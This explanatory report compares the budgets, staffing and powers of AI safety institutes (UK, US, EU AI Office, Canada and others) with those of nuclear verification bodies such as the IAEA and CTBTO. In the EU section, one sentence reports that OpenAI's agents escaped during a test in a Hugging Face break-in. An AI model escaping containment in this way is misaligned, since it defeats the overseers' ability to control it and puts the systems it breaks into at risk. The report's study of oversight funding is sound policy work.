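NIST's own request is a partial check on the $84 million estimate. NIST asks for $16.05 million for 34 new positions, or about $472,000 each, including all contracts and equipment. At that rate, 184 positions would cost $87 million, close to the estimate, although NIST plans lower salaries and far more spending on everything else. A cost of $450,000 to $500,000 per employee therefore looks reasonable for this kind of work in the US government. It is much harder to say how many employees the center needs,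 and the estimate of that number relies on the judgement of people who mostly test AI for a living.

### The $850 million comparison

The Institute for Progress also says that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to its institute. That is ten times the UK institute's budget of about $85 million, so the estimate is correct only if the US government spends ten times as much overall as the British government.

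The US federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, and the British government roughly £1.3 trillion, or $1.7 trillion. In proportion to total government spending, the US equivalent of the British sum is therefore about $350 million, which differs from the think tank's figure. The think tank may have counted British spending more narrowly.

Either number reflects priorities more than need. Testing a model takes the same staff and computing in Washington as in London, and a country with four times the budget does not have four times as many models to test. Still, cost is a weak excuse for spending less, since $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter.

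### The $100 million draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a June discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. That is $16 million more than the equipped center would cost, but the money would have to cover more work.

The draft gives the director 27 duties. They include familiar ones, such as testing American and foreign models, and some that have little to do with testing, such as listing the occupations for which workers most need AI training. The main addition is a requirement that large AI developers have outside auditors check their safety practices. The center would license the auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest, read the audit reports and refer possible violations to the attorney general. This would be the closest thing the United States has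 to an AI inspectorate, though private auditors would visit the companies.

The center could also charge fees to the auditors and to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, enough to recover its costs but no more. If the fees covered all its costs, the center would depend on the industry instead of an annual appropriation, although fees fixed by a public rule give a company less influence than a donation it can withdraw.

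The draft would make hiring easier by removing a 15-person limit on a special NIST hiring power and letting the center pay specialists up to the vice president's salary. But the section expires after three years, which makes the center unattractive to people who would have to leave permanent jobs in industry.

### Directors, unpublished tests and the White House

The center's problems in 2026 came from turnover in its leadership and had little to do with money. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July. A department official said that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks,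 but Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

The center also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some secrecy is reasonable, but the UK institute still publishes general results. When NIST asked for the $16 million, it chose the number of published reports as its measure of success and set a target of four a year, even if Congress refused the increase.

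In the autumn, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so it is unclear what the officials have to report or whether anyone can change their findings. Trump had just announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), so the White House was taking more control of AI policy generally.

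Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury a finding that hurts an American company. The administration wants American AI to dominate world markets, so a report that a leading American model helps people build weapons would be awkward for it. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argues for leaving such questions to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Even if nobody interferes, outsiders will have less reason to trust a favourable result.

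Others think that being closer to the president could help the center. Its obscurity inside the Commerce Department has left it with $10 million a year for three years and a series of short-lived directors. If the White House relies on its tests, the center may get more money and more cooperation from companies. Its warnings about a dangerous model would also reach people who could act on them.

So far there is more evidence for the first reading, though not much. The center had already stopped publishing by August, apparently before the new arrangement began, so the arrangement may not be the cause. The $27 million request, the main sign of financial support, also came before the arrangement, so it doesn't show that the White House link is helping. Publishing again, including results that embarrass American developers, would be a stronger sign of the center's independence.

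Direct access to the White House is not necessarily a problem. The House draft would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council, but it would put this access in law, alongside an annual report to Congress and published summaries of the audits, which are checks that an informal arrangement lacks.

### Other bodies that share the work

The center's budget is only part of what the United States spends on overseeing AI. NIST has about another $45 million for AI in 2026, much of it for research, standards and testing by its Information Technology Laboratory. NIST also wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that many organisations use. Some of NIST's other AI work overlaps with the center's, and a reorganisation could move millions of dollars between the two budgets without changing the work.

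The center needs other agencies' help with its most sensitive tests. The Institute for Progress assumes that the center would develop its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with the Department of Homeland Security and the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories. The center cannot easily hire a nuclear weapons designer, and has little reason to, because the laboratories already employ them. The intelligence agencies collect information on foreign AI projects. Their spending on this is secret or part of much larger budgets, so outsiders cannot add it to the center's $10 million.

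Export controls are a much larger expense. The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, restricts sales of advanced technology, including AI chips. It received $235 million for 2026, according to a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee. For 2027, the committee proposes $414.2 million in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The proposed increase of $179 million would pay for two equipped centers. The bureau also deals with many other goods, so only some of this money goes to AI. But checking where chips go is closer to the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material than any of the center's work is.

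Leading AI developers will pay for some oversight themselves. In a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, they agreed to hire outside auditors. The auditors' fees will not appear in the federal budget, and could exceed the center's funding if the audits are thorough. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were keeping to the accord.

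## The EU AI Office and the institutes of other countries

The EU AI Office has legal powers that the British, American and other national institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to order the developer of a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents, open the model to testing and fix serious problems. Developers can be fined for refusing. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has more than 140 staff, about 40 of whom work on the safety of the most capable models. Its initial funding was €46.5 million (about $50 million). Canada's institute gets about C$10 million a year.

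### What the Office can make a developer do

Most of the EU's AI Act concerns finished products, such as software that screens job applicants, and national authorities do most of the enforcing. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Only the AI Office can enforce those rules, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a research note for the European Parliament.

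Every provider of such a model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. A model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it reaches a set level of capability or the Commission designates it. Its provider must then also assess and reduce large-scale dangers, including cyberattacks, loss of control and help with weapons. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them for the first year, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

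*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Office's powers escalate. The Office first asks for technical documents, reports on the model and similar material. If the answers are not enough, or if its panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give access, which can include the source code. If the Office finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market.

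At several points the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before going further. If the developer offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. This is quicker than a court case, but a vague promise would leave the Office with little to enforce.

The largest possible fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies only to companies with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at over €9 billion, nearly 200 times the Office's start-up budget.

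The Office acted quickly, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. When the Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, it opened a case against X within months. But none of the first cases led to a fine in the first year, so early requests for information don't necessarily mean quick penalties.

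IAEA inspectors can make routine visits without any suspicion, whereas the AI Office needs grounds before it can evaluate a model. The Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, and it is less clear whether they cover a model that a company uses only internally. Internal use can be dangerous too, as the Hugging Face break-in showed in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

The new powers still matter because without them European officials depend on companies to offer access to their models. In spring 2026, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU could cope with Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, and the Commission replied that access would become mandatory, where necessary, in August.

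### About 40 people for the most capable models

The best official headcount comes from that same reply, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The European Commission's *European AI Office* web page gives an older figure of more than 125.

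Other counts are slightly lower. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit in late July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined 71 for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. The difference between 36 and "over 40" could come from departures or whether the count includes people on loan. About half of the Office works on the law and on model safety, and the rest works on areas such as robotics, health care and helping European companies adopt AI.

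Using the total of 140 would therefore exaggerate the EU's capacity to test models. The EU's safety unit has fewer than half as many people as the UK institute has technical staff, and it also has to enforce a law.

The Office has grown, though. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission originally planned for about 100 staff, with 80 recruited from elsewhere and 20 transferred from within. By December 2024 the Office had about 85, only about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act, according to European Business Review. The Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two enforcement units during 2027, which would bring those units to roughly 111.

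Critics want more staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued for at least 200 people in those two units. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Both numbers are judgements, because nobody has yet enforced a law like this and measured how much staff time it takes.

The AI Office may find it harder to fill posts than to create them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (about September 2025) reports advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax to pay. That is decent pay in most fields, but the best technical staff at AI companies can earn millions. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must also be EU citizens, and there is pressure to spread jobs among the 27 member states. The UK institute can hire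 people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts and pays more than the usual civil service rates. At least two people had left the AI Office for the UK institute that year, although one of the Office's early recruits had come from there.

For more than a year after it opened, the Office had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has since taken the adviser post, and a panel of 60 independent experts has begun to meet. The panel can help with evaluations and warn the Office about risks, but its members are advisers and can't replace full-time staff.

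A deeper objection is that a regulator may be the wrong body to do this testing. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a briefing from about September 2024 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that the EU gave the Office the duties of a safety institute as an afterthought. Companies may be less open with a body that can fine them. The briefing suggests leaving the Office to enforce the law and giving the scientific work to a new institution.

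That argument looked stronger before August 2026, when the Office had to rely on companies' goodwill. Now it can demand access, so it depends less on their goodwill. But staff still need to understand what they are given, and a company under threat of a fine might answer every question correctly without volunteering anything useful. The replies to the August requests should give some indication of which problem is worse.

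### The Office's budget and its contractors

The Commission took the €46.5 million for setting up the AI Office from existing budgets, and the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027 included no extra money for the Office. The sum has no stated period, so it can't be converted into an annual budget. The Office is also part of a larger Commission department, which makes its running costs hard to separate.

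One part of the cost is much clearer. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving the Office more work, and the proposal, published by the Council of the EU, came with an estimate of the bill:

| Cost of the added tasks | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for contract staff and national experts | €2.4 million | €4.9 million |
| Pay for permanent officials | €0.9 million | €0.9 million |
| Technical and administrative costs | €0.7 million | €1.9 million |
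| **Total** | **€4.1 million** | **€7.7 million** |

The 2026 figure is lower because it covers only half a year of pay for the contract staff and national experts. The 2027 figure is for 53 full-time posts, which gives:

€7.7 million ÷ 53 = about €146,000 per post

That is about $158,000, a third of the roughly $472,000 per new position in the US center's 2027 request. Part of the gap exists because the American figure includes far more contracts and equipment. Lower pay in the EU is another reason, and it means the EU can afford more people for the same money if candidates are willing to take the jobs.

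The added tasks became law in July 2026, in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Office now supervises AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, such as AI for law enforcement and border management. Even with these exceptions, the Office is now responsible for many products as well as their underlying models.

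Of the 53 posts, the Commission planned to fill 15 by moving existing staff and 38 with new people. The 38 may largely be the same posts as the 40 or so expected in 2027, since the numbers are so close. If so, the expansion would mostly cover the new products and do little for the oversight of the most capable models. The money would come from other parts of the EU's digital programme, including its AI budget. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the amended law commits the Commission to giving the Office adequate staff, money and technical resources, although "adequate" is open to interpretation.

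The Office also buys expertise. In 2025 it offered contracts worth €9.08 million (about $9.8 million) for technical help with AI safety, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the six contracts each cover a type of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, worth about €1.8 million
- cyberattacks, about €2 million
- loss of control, about €1.8 million
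- harmful manipulation
- wider risks to society

The three amounts come from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. They leave roughly €3.5 million for the other three contracts. The contractors hold workshops on how a model could cause harm and build tests for it. FAR.AI, an American nonprofit research group, leads the consortium that won the weapons contract. It will supply descriptions of possible threats, tests based on them and assessments of leading models, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

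Contracts with outside groups avoid two of the Office's hiring problems, since these groups can pay what they like and employ people who aren't EU citizens. But much of the knowledge stays with the contractor. To challenge a developer over a test result, the Office needs someone on its own staff who understands the test well enough to defend it.

These figures exclude the budgets of national authorities, which are part of the cost of enforcing the AI Act. These authorities have no power over general-purpose models but are responsible for the rest of the Act. Each of the 27 member states was supposed to name its authorities by August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission's list had a contact point for only eight states.

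### Institutes in other countries

Canada's institute has the simplest budget of those outside Britain and the United States. The federal government allotted it C$50 million over five years in its 2024 budget. That averages C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million at an approximate rate of 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar.

In 2022, Singapore's government gave a S$50 million set-up grant (then about $37 million) to the Digital Trust Centre, a research body that later became the country's AI safety institute. The institute works on testing, safer model design and ways of showing where online content came from. The Centre for Future Generations could not tell how much of the grant was left in 2024, so the grant can't be converted into a yearly budget for AI safety.

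The same briefing lists the funding for Japan and France as "unclear". Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, is part of a government technology agency and works on test methods and standards. In France, a computer science institute and a national measurement laboratory started a joint evaluation centre in July 2024. They design tests, provide the computers to run them and organise regular rounds of evaluation. In 2025 France brought them together with its cybersecurity agency in a national institute.

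Other governments have also built on existing organisations. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research centre. India announced one in January 2025 that shares the work among universities and other partners. Australia announced its own in November 2025. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing research bodies that appeared in early 2025. It represents China in discussions abroad, but it is not a single government testing laboratory like Britain's institute.

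### The international network and its joint tests

In May 2024, nine countries and the EU agreed to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Digital Watch. India and China were not among the founders. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

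The network is meant to help its members do similar work in similar ways. The European Commission's *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that members committed to working more closely on research, testing and guidance, including on how to interpret test results, and to sharing technical tools with countries at all stages of development. None of these aims is verification, so the network is not an early version of the IAEA.

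Members also test models together. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, they examined how well the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, worked in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay, Korean and French. The institutes translated thousands of prompts, adapting them where a literal translation would have made little sense. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the safeguards. An AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language also reviewed them.

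The safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The AI grader's reliability also varied by language. A cheap automated test could therefore show a model to be safe in Swahili only because the grader had graded the answers incorrectly. Human reviewers can catch these errors, but they add to the cost of testing each language.

This is a good use of a network, because no single institute is likely to employ reviewers for all ten languages. A small institute can contribute something that a large one lacks, and every member gets the results. The exercise also needed no special access, because both models were open-weight. Joint tests of an unreleased model would require the developer to trust every institute that took part.

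Common methods could also save developers work, because a company wouldn't have to repeat a test that institutes in several countries accept. The AI Office could gain the most from common methods, as it can require developers to supply information and might use tests that other members have already paid for. But its legal powers don't extend to the rest of the network, and the confidential documents it collects may be hard to share.

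### A partial yearly total

Adding the yearly budgets that are clear enough to count gives about $100 million:

| Institute | Period | Budget | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | April 2026 to March 2027 | £60 million | $78 million |
| US center | October 2025 to September 2026 | $15 million | $15 million |
| Canadian institute | Average over five years | C$10 million | $7 million |
| **Total** | | | **about $100 million** |

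Britain accounts for more than three-quarters of this total. The total falls to about $95 million without the US center's loan. It rises to about $139 million if the extra £120 million the British government announced in October is spread evenly over the four years from April 2026.

The EU AI Office is the largest known omission from the total. Its €46.5 million was a one-off sum, the €4.1 million for 2026 covers only its added tasks, and the safety contracts can't be converted to an annual figure without knowing how long they run. Singapore's grant is missing for a similar reason. The total also excludes Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, France, Kenya and China, as well as any costs of the international network.

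These omissions could be substantial. In October 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that most institutes had yearly budgets of around $10 million, according to the personal website veda.ng. That estimate is old and second-hand, but if it is roughly right, half a dozen missing institutes would add around $60 million, not counting the EU. Free access to public supercomputers, staff on loan and the developers' own testing costs would add more.

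## The budgets side by side, and what the gap shows

The UK institute's planned budget for 2026/27 is more than half the size of the CTBTO's 2026 budget, even before the increase that ministers announced in October. This is odd, because the UK institute is a single government's team for testing AI models, while the CTBTO runs a monitoring network in 89 countries. The US center, by contrast, has about a tenth as much money as the CTBTO if its loan is counted, and 7% as much if it isn't.

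### Five bodies in one table

The budgets below are for 2026 or the closest financial year, at the exchange rate of 4 December 2026.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Share on technical work | Equipment | Legal right of access | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | €171.4 million (about $185 million) | About 800 | About 90% of spending | Cameras, seals, detectors, laboratories near Vienna | Yes, in states with safeguards agreements | Over 1,300 sites |
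| CTBTO | $80.6 million plus €58.7 million ($144 million) | 325 | 67% of staff | 301 installed stations, a data centre | No inspections until the treaty is in force | Nuclear explosions anywhere |
| UK institute | £60 million ($78 million) | Over 100 technical, plus other teams | Unclear | Priority use of public supercomputers | No | Open models, and closed ones by agreement |
| US center | $15 million with the loan | Probably 15 to 40 | Unclear | Unclear | No | Target of at least four published evaluations in 2027 |
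| EU AI Office | No yearly figure | Over 140 | About 29% of staff | Unclear; contractors build many of the tests | Yes, since August 2026 | General-purpose models on the EU market |

The staff numbers for the IAEA and the US center are estimates, and the technical shares measure different things. The IAEA's 90% is the share of money left after management and shared corporate services. The CTBTO's 67% is the share of its staff in verification jobs, which rises to 74% among professional staff, according to the CTBTO. The EU's 29% covers only the AI safety unit and excludes the lawyers who enforce the rules.

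A count of AI models tested wouldn't mean much, even though it would be the natural match for the IAEA's 1,300 sites. An afternoon's check for one danger and a month of attacks by experts would each add one to the count.

Another arms control body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), verifies the global ban on those weapons with a yearly budget of €83 million, or about $90 million. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of that in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid. The remaining $67 million or so is less than the UK institute's budget. The OPCW's new head warned that it might have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

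Australia's AI institute has one of the smaller budgets, at A$29.9 million over four years. That averages about US$5 million a year, at roughly 65 US cents to the Australian dollar. The total includes A$3.5 million for the financial year in which AAP's *AI on a budget* reported on the institute. In a Senate hearing, independent senator David Pocock asked why it gets so little compared with the British and Canadian institutes.

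| Body | Yearly budget | Compared with the CTBTO | Compared with IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | $90 million | 62% | 48% |
| UK institute | $78 million | 54% | 42% |
| US center, with loan | $15 million | 10% | 8% |
| US center, without loan | $10 million | 7% | 5% |
| Canadian institute | $7 million | 5% | 4% |
| Australian institute | $5 million | 3% | 3% |

The October increase would raise the UK institute's budget to between £90 million and £120 million a year, depending on how long the money has to last. That is 81% to 108% of the budget of the CTBTO, which monitors the world for nuclear tests. States have frozen the CTBTO's budget until the end of 2027.

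If Congress approved the $27 million request, the US center's budget would be 19% of the CTBTO's. The $84 million that the Institute for Progress recommends would raise that to 58%. The IAEA and CTBTO together have about $329 million for verification and related work, more than three times the roughly $100 million in AI safety institute budgets that are clear enough to add up.

### Costs outside the budgets

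The nuclear figures leave out a lot of work that governments pay for at home. The IAEA's 24 support programmes develop detectors and train inspectors at no charge to the agency. If each were worth €2 million a year, which is a guess, they would add €48 million, or more than a quarter of the safeguards budget. Host states maintain the CTBTO's 120 auxiliary seismic stations. Plant operators and national authorities keep the nuclear material accounts that IAEA inspectors check.

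The IAEA also records most of its administration under a separate programme. With a proportional share of that included, safeguards would cost €218.9 million, and the UK institute's budget would be 33% of the safeguards budget instead of 42%. This may overcorrect, because DSIT's figure for the UK institute covers research and development money, and some British administration may also be in another account.

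Including nuclear safety spending changes the comparison more. Safeguards inspectors check whether anyone has taken nuclear material, while national regulators check whether a reactor is likely to melt down. The American regulator alone has a budget of roughly $1 billion a year. The AI institutes test both for misuse and for models that behave dangerously on their own, so they have some of the duties of both kinds of nuclear body. Comparing their budgets only with safeguards spending makes them look more generous than they are.

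The main government costs missing from the AI budgets are public supercomputers and classified testing. The US figure is especially unreliable because the national laboratories and intelligence agencies do much of the sensitive work. Agencies can also lend each other staff without charge. The Institute for Progress suggests that the center borrow specialists whose home agencies keep paying them, which would enlarge its team but not its budget.

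AI companies also test their own models, and probably spend far more on testing than the institutes do. Counting that as oversight would mean also counting what nuclear plants spend on measuring and guarding their own material. It makes more sense to leave both out, because an outside inspector's job is to check what the owner reports.

With these corrections, the UK institute's budget still looks about the same size as the CTBTO's or the OPCW's. The US center's budget is roughly a tenth of the CTBTO's, but it is a poor measure of what the US government spends on testing AI.

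### The industries they watch

The IAEA monitors a nuclear power industry that has hardly grown this century. *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"* (Findlay, 2025), a paper commissioned by the US nonprofit NTI, cites a count of 407 power reactors in mid-2023, down from a peak of 438 in 2002. Between those years, 99 reactors started up and 105 closed.

The same paper has enough figures for a rough estimate of what the industry spends and earns. New reactors add 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity a year. The two-unit Vogtle plant in Georgia, probably the most expensive ever built, cost $35 billion including finance and has a capacity of about 2.2 gigawatts. If every new reactor cost as much per gigawatt as Vogtle, the world would spend:

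5.5 gigawatts × ($35 billion ÷ 2.2 gigawatts) = about $88 billion a year

For electricity sales, the starting point is the IAEA's high projection for 2050. That is 950 gigawatts, or 2.5 times present capacity, so the world has about 380 gigawatts now. If reactors run 80% of the time and their electricity sells for $60 per megawatt-hour, the yearly sales are:

380,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 80% × $60 = about $160 billion

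For AI, the closest equivalent is capital spending by the largest data-centre builders. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) lists 2026 plans of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, for a total of as much as $740 billion.

| Oversight budget | Industry figure | Oversight per $1,000 |
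|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards, $185 million | New reactors, $88 billion | $2.10 |
| IAEA safeguards, $185 million | Nuclear electricity, $160 billion | $1.16 |
| AI institutes' partial total, $100 million | Four companies' capital spending, $740 billion | $0.14 |
| UK institute, $78 million | The same | $0.11 |
| US center, $15 million | The same | $0.02 |

Per dollar of industry capital spending, nuclear safeguards get about 16 times as much funding as AI testing. The CTBTO isn't in the table because nobody is supposed to conduct nuclear tests, so it has no industry to watch.

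$740 billion a year is about $84 million an hour, which is also the yearly cost of the Institute for Progress's fully equipped US center. In nuclear power, the Vogtle plant's $17 billion cost overrun would pay for the IAEA's safeguards work for about 90 years.

These comparisons are a bad way to set a budget because the amount they imply for AI institutes changes with the price of reactors, even if nothing about AI changes. To match the nuclear ratio of $2.10, AI institutes would need about $1.6 billion a year. If reactors cost $5 billion per gigawatt, which is closer to the price in countries that build them cheaply, the ratio rises to $6.70 and the institutes would need $5 billion a year.

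The industry totals also include much that the inspectors don't examine. Well over half of the world's nuclear capacity is in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, where the IAEA has fewer duties. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, and much of the rest pays for ordinary cloud computing. Higher spending on chips also doesn't in itself make a developer's model harder to test.

Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* earlier compared institute funding with private AI investment. According to its notes, the result for the EU depends on an assumed five-year period, because the EU had not said how long the AI Office's €46.5 million in start-up money was meant to last. Spread over five years, that is about $10 million a year, which would raise the institutes' partial total by a tenth.

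The industry comparison does rule out one explanation of the gap. AI institutes aren't small because the industry they watch is small.

### From nuclear budgets to AI budgets

People have compared AI with nuclear power for years, mostly to argue about institutions. An article from CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, lists OpenAI's head Sam Altman and the AI commentators Gary Marcus and Rumman Chowdhury among those who wanted an agency like the IAEA for AI. The opponents it names are Bill Drexel, Michael Depp, Ian J. Stewart, Matt Korda and Divyansh Kaushik, all of whom it describes as nuclear experts.

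Supporting an "IAEA for AI" doesn't commit anyone to a particular budget. To get from the IAEA's budget to an AI budget, one needs an argument like this:

1. States spend roughly enough on nuclear verification.
2. The risks from advanced AI are comparable to those from nuclear weapons.
3. Checking AI is similar enough to checking nuclear activities for the costs to carry over.
4. Therefore, AI oversight needs at least as much money as nuclear verification.

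If the argument works, governments should spend at least $185 million a year on AI oversight, or $329 million if the benchmark includes the CTBTO. Every premise has problems, though some of those problems make the conclusion stronger.

### Whether nuclear verification has enough money

The IAEA calls its limited safeguards budget a fundamental and recurring challenge, according to WTTL's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA*, a news item on a report by the US Congress's audit office. The agency also has a policy against paying inspectors' salaries from voluntary contributions, so the frozen regular budget limits how many inspectors it can employ, even if donors pay for better detectors.

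*Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), a guide from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, shows that the part of the IAEA's planned work without regular funding has grown since 2018.

A shortage strengthens the argument, because if $185 million is too little for nuclear safeguards, it is a minimum for AI and not a target. This explains the "at least" in the conclusion. But the shortage is fairly small, even by the IAEA's own estimate. All the verification work it has planned for 2026, funded or not, costs €223.7 million, which would raise the nuclear benchmark 31% above the operating budget.

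The IAEA's future needs could be much greater. Findlay expects new reactors in countries with no nuclear industry to add the most work, especially if they use unfamiliar designs. He doesn't estimate the cost and says even the IAEA's secretariat can't predict safeguards costs for the coming decades. If the agency can't do so with almost 70 years of experience and knowledge of where nearly every reactor is, precise figures for the cost of AI oversight in 2040 probably deserve scrutiny.

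The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month. People can argue about the 8 kg, but the agency can use this standard to estimate how many inspections it needs. AI institutes have no agreed standard for how soon they should discover that a new model can help build a weapon, or how sure they have to be. Until governments set one, they can't tell whether $78 million is too much or too little.

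### Comparing the risks

Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, and there is little serious dispute about what a nuclear war would do. The worst harms from AI are still forecasts, and experts disagree greatly about them, so calling them comparable to the harms of nuclear war is a judgement.

Governments already treat some AI releases as security events, though a wave of cyberattacks would be less serious than a nuclear war. According to the Institute for Progress, the US government responded within days to the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could carry out large cyberattacks with little human help. The White House set up an emergency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to a hurried meeting.

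A more basic problem is that the right amount to spend on a risk depends on how much of it the next dollar would remove, not just on how large it is. If $100 million of inspections would cut one danger by a tenth and an equally large one by a thousandth, it would be silly to split the money evenly.

A supporter of bigger AI budgets can answer that even a tiny reduction would be worth paying for. Take a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. If an institute lowered its yearly probability by one in 100,000, the expected benefit would be:

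$10 trillion ÷ 100,000 = $100 million a year

That equals the combined budget of the institutes for which clear figures exist. The sums are so small next to the possible damage that the institutes don't have to be very effective to be worth the money. A reader could reasonably accept this argument without much convincing, but it doesn't depend on the IAEA. Anyone who accepts it has a case for funding AI institutes whatever nuclear inspections cost. Learning that the IAEA has $185 million won't change the mind of a reader who thinks the institutes achieve nothing.

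### Counting uranium and testing models

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that the tasks are alike. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI because it is mostly software, has countless uses and is intangible, which makes it difficult or impossible to contain.

Careful accounting can reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the plant has 8 kg less afterward. Copying an AI model's files leaves the original in place, so the IAEA's formula for material unaccounted for would give zero even if someone had stolen the entire model.

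Nuclear material is also predictable. A kilogram of uranium-235 that an inspector measured last year has the same properties this year, so a seal on the container saves inspectors much of the work of measuring it again. An AI model can do new things when its developer retrains it or when users give it better tools. A low score on a test may also only mean that the testers chose a poor setup. The Institute for Progress points out that testers have to try different setups to find out the most a model can do, and then read hundreds of pages of its output to check that a success or failure was genuine.

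Some parts of AI, however, are physical. Chatham House itself accepts that training can take supercomputers and heavy investment. Inspectors can count chips and data centres, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But an inspector who counts chips learns only how much computing a company could have done, not what the resulting model will do.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes a more useful approach than arguing about the whole agency at once. She goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state and asks whether each has an equivalent for AI. She rates them on how technically hard they would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want them and how long they would take. She doesn't argue for or against an international AI agency. She discusses three of the tools in detail:

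| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | How feasible now |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Collection of model releases, research papers, leaks and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosures by developers, such as incidents and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low |

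The most transferable of the three activities also costs little to run. The IAEA's database gathers new items automatically twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries for their countries. All of the agency's information analysis takes 8% of the safeguards budget. The lists of nuclear material support the work of the inspection divisions, which take 40%. So in these three examples, we can learn little about the largest costs from the activity that transfers best.

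Krawec gives the low rating because no international body has the authority to demand a list of chips, not because she thinks listing them is technically hopeless. If governments created such a body, hardware inventories would look much more practical, and the nuclear comparison would be stronger. She also notes that there are no formal standards for verifying AI development, and that verification needs a benchmark to check against.

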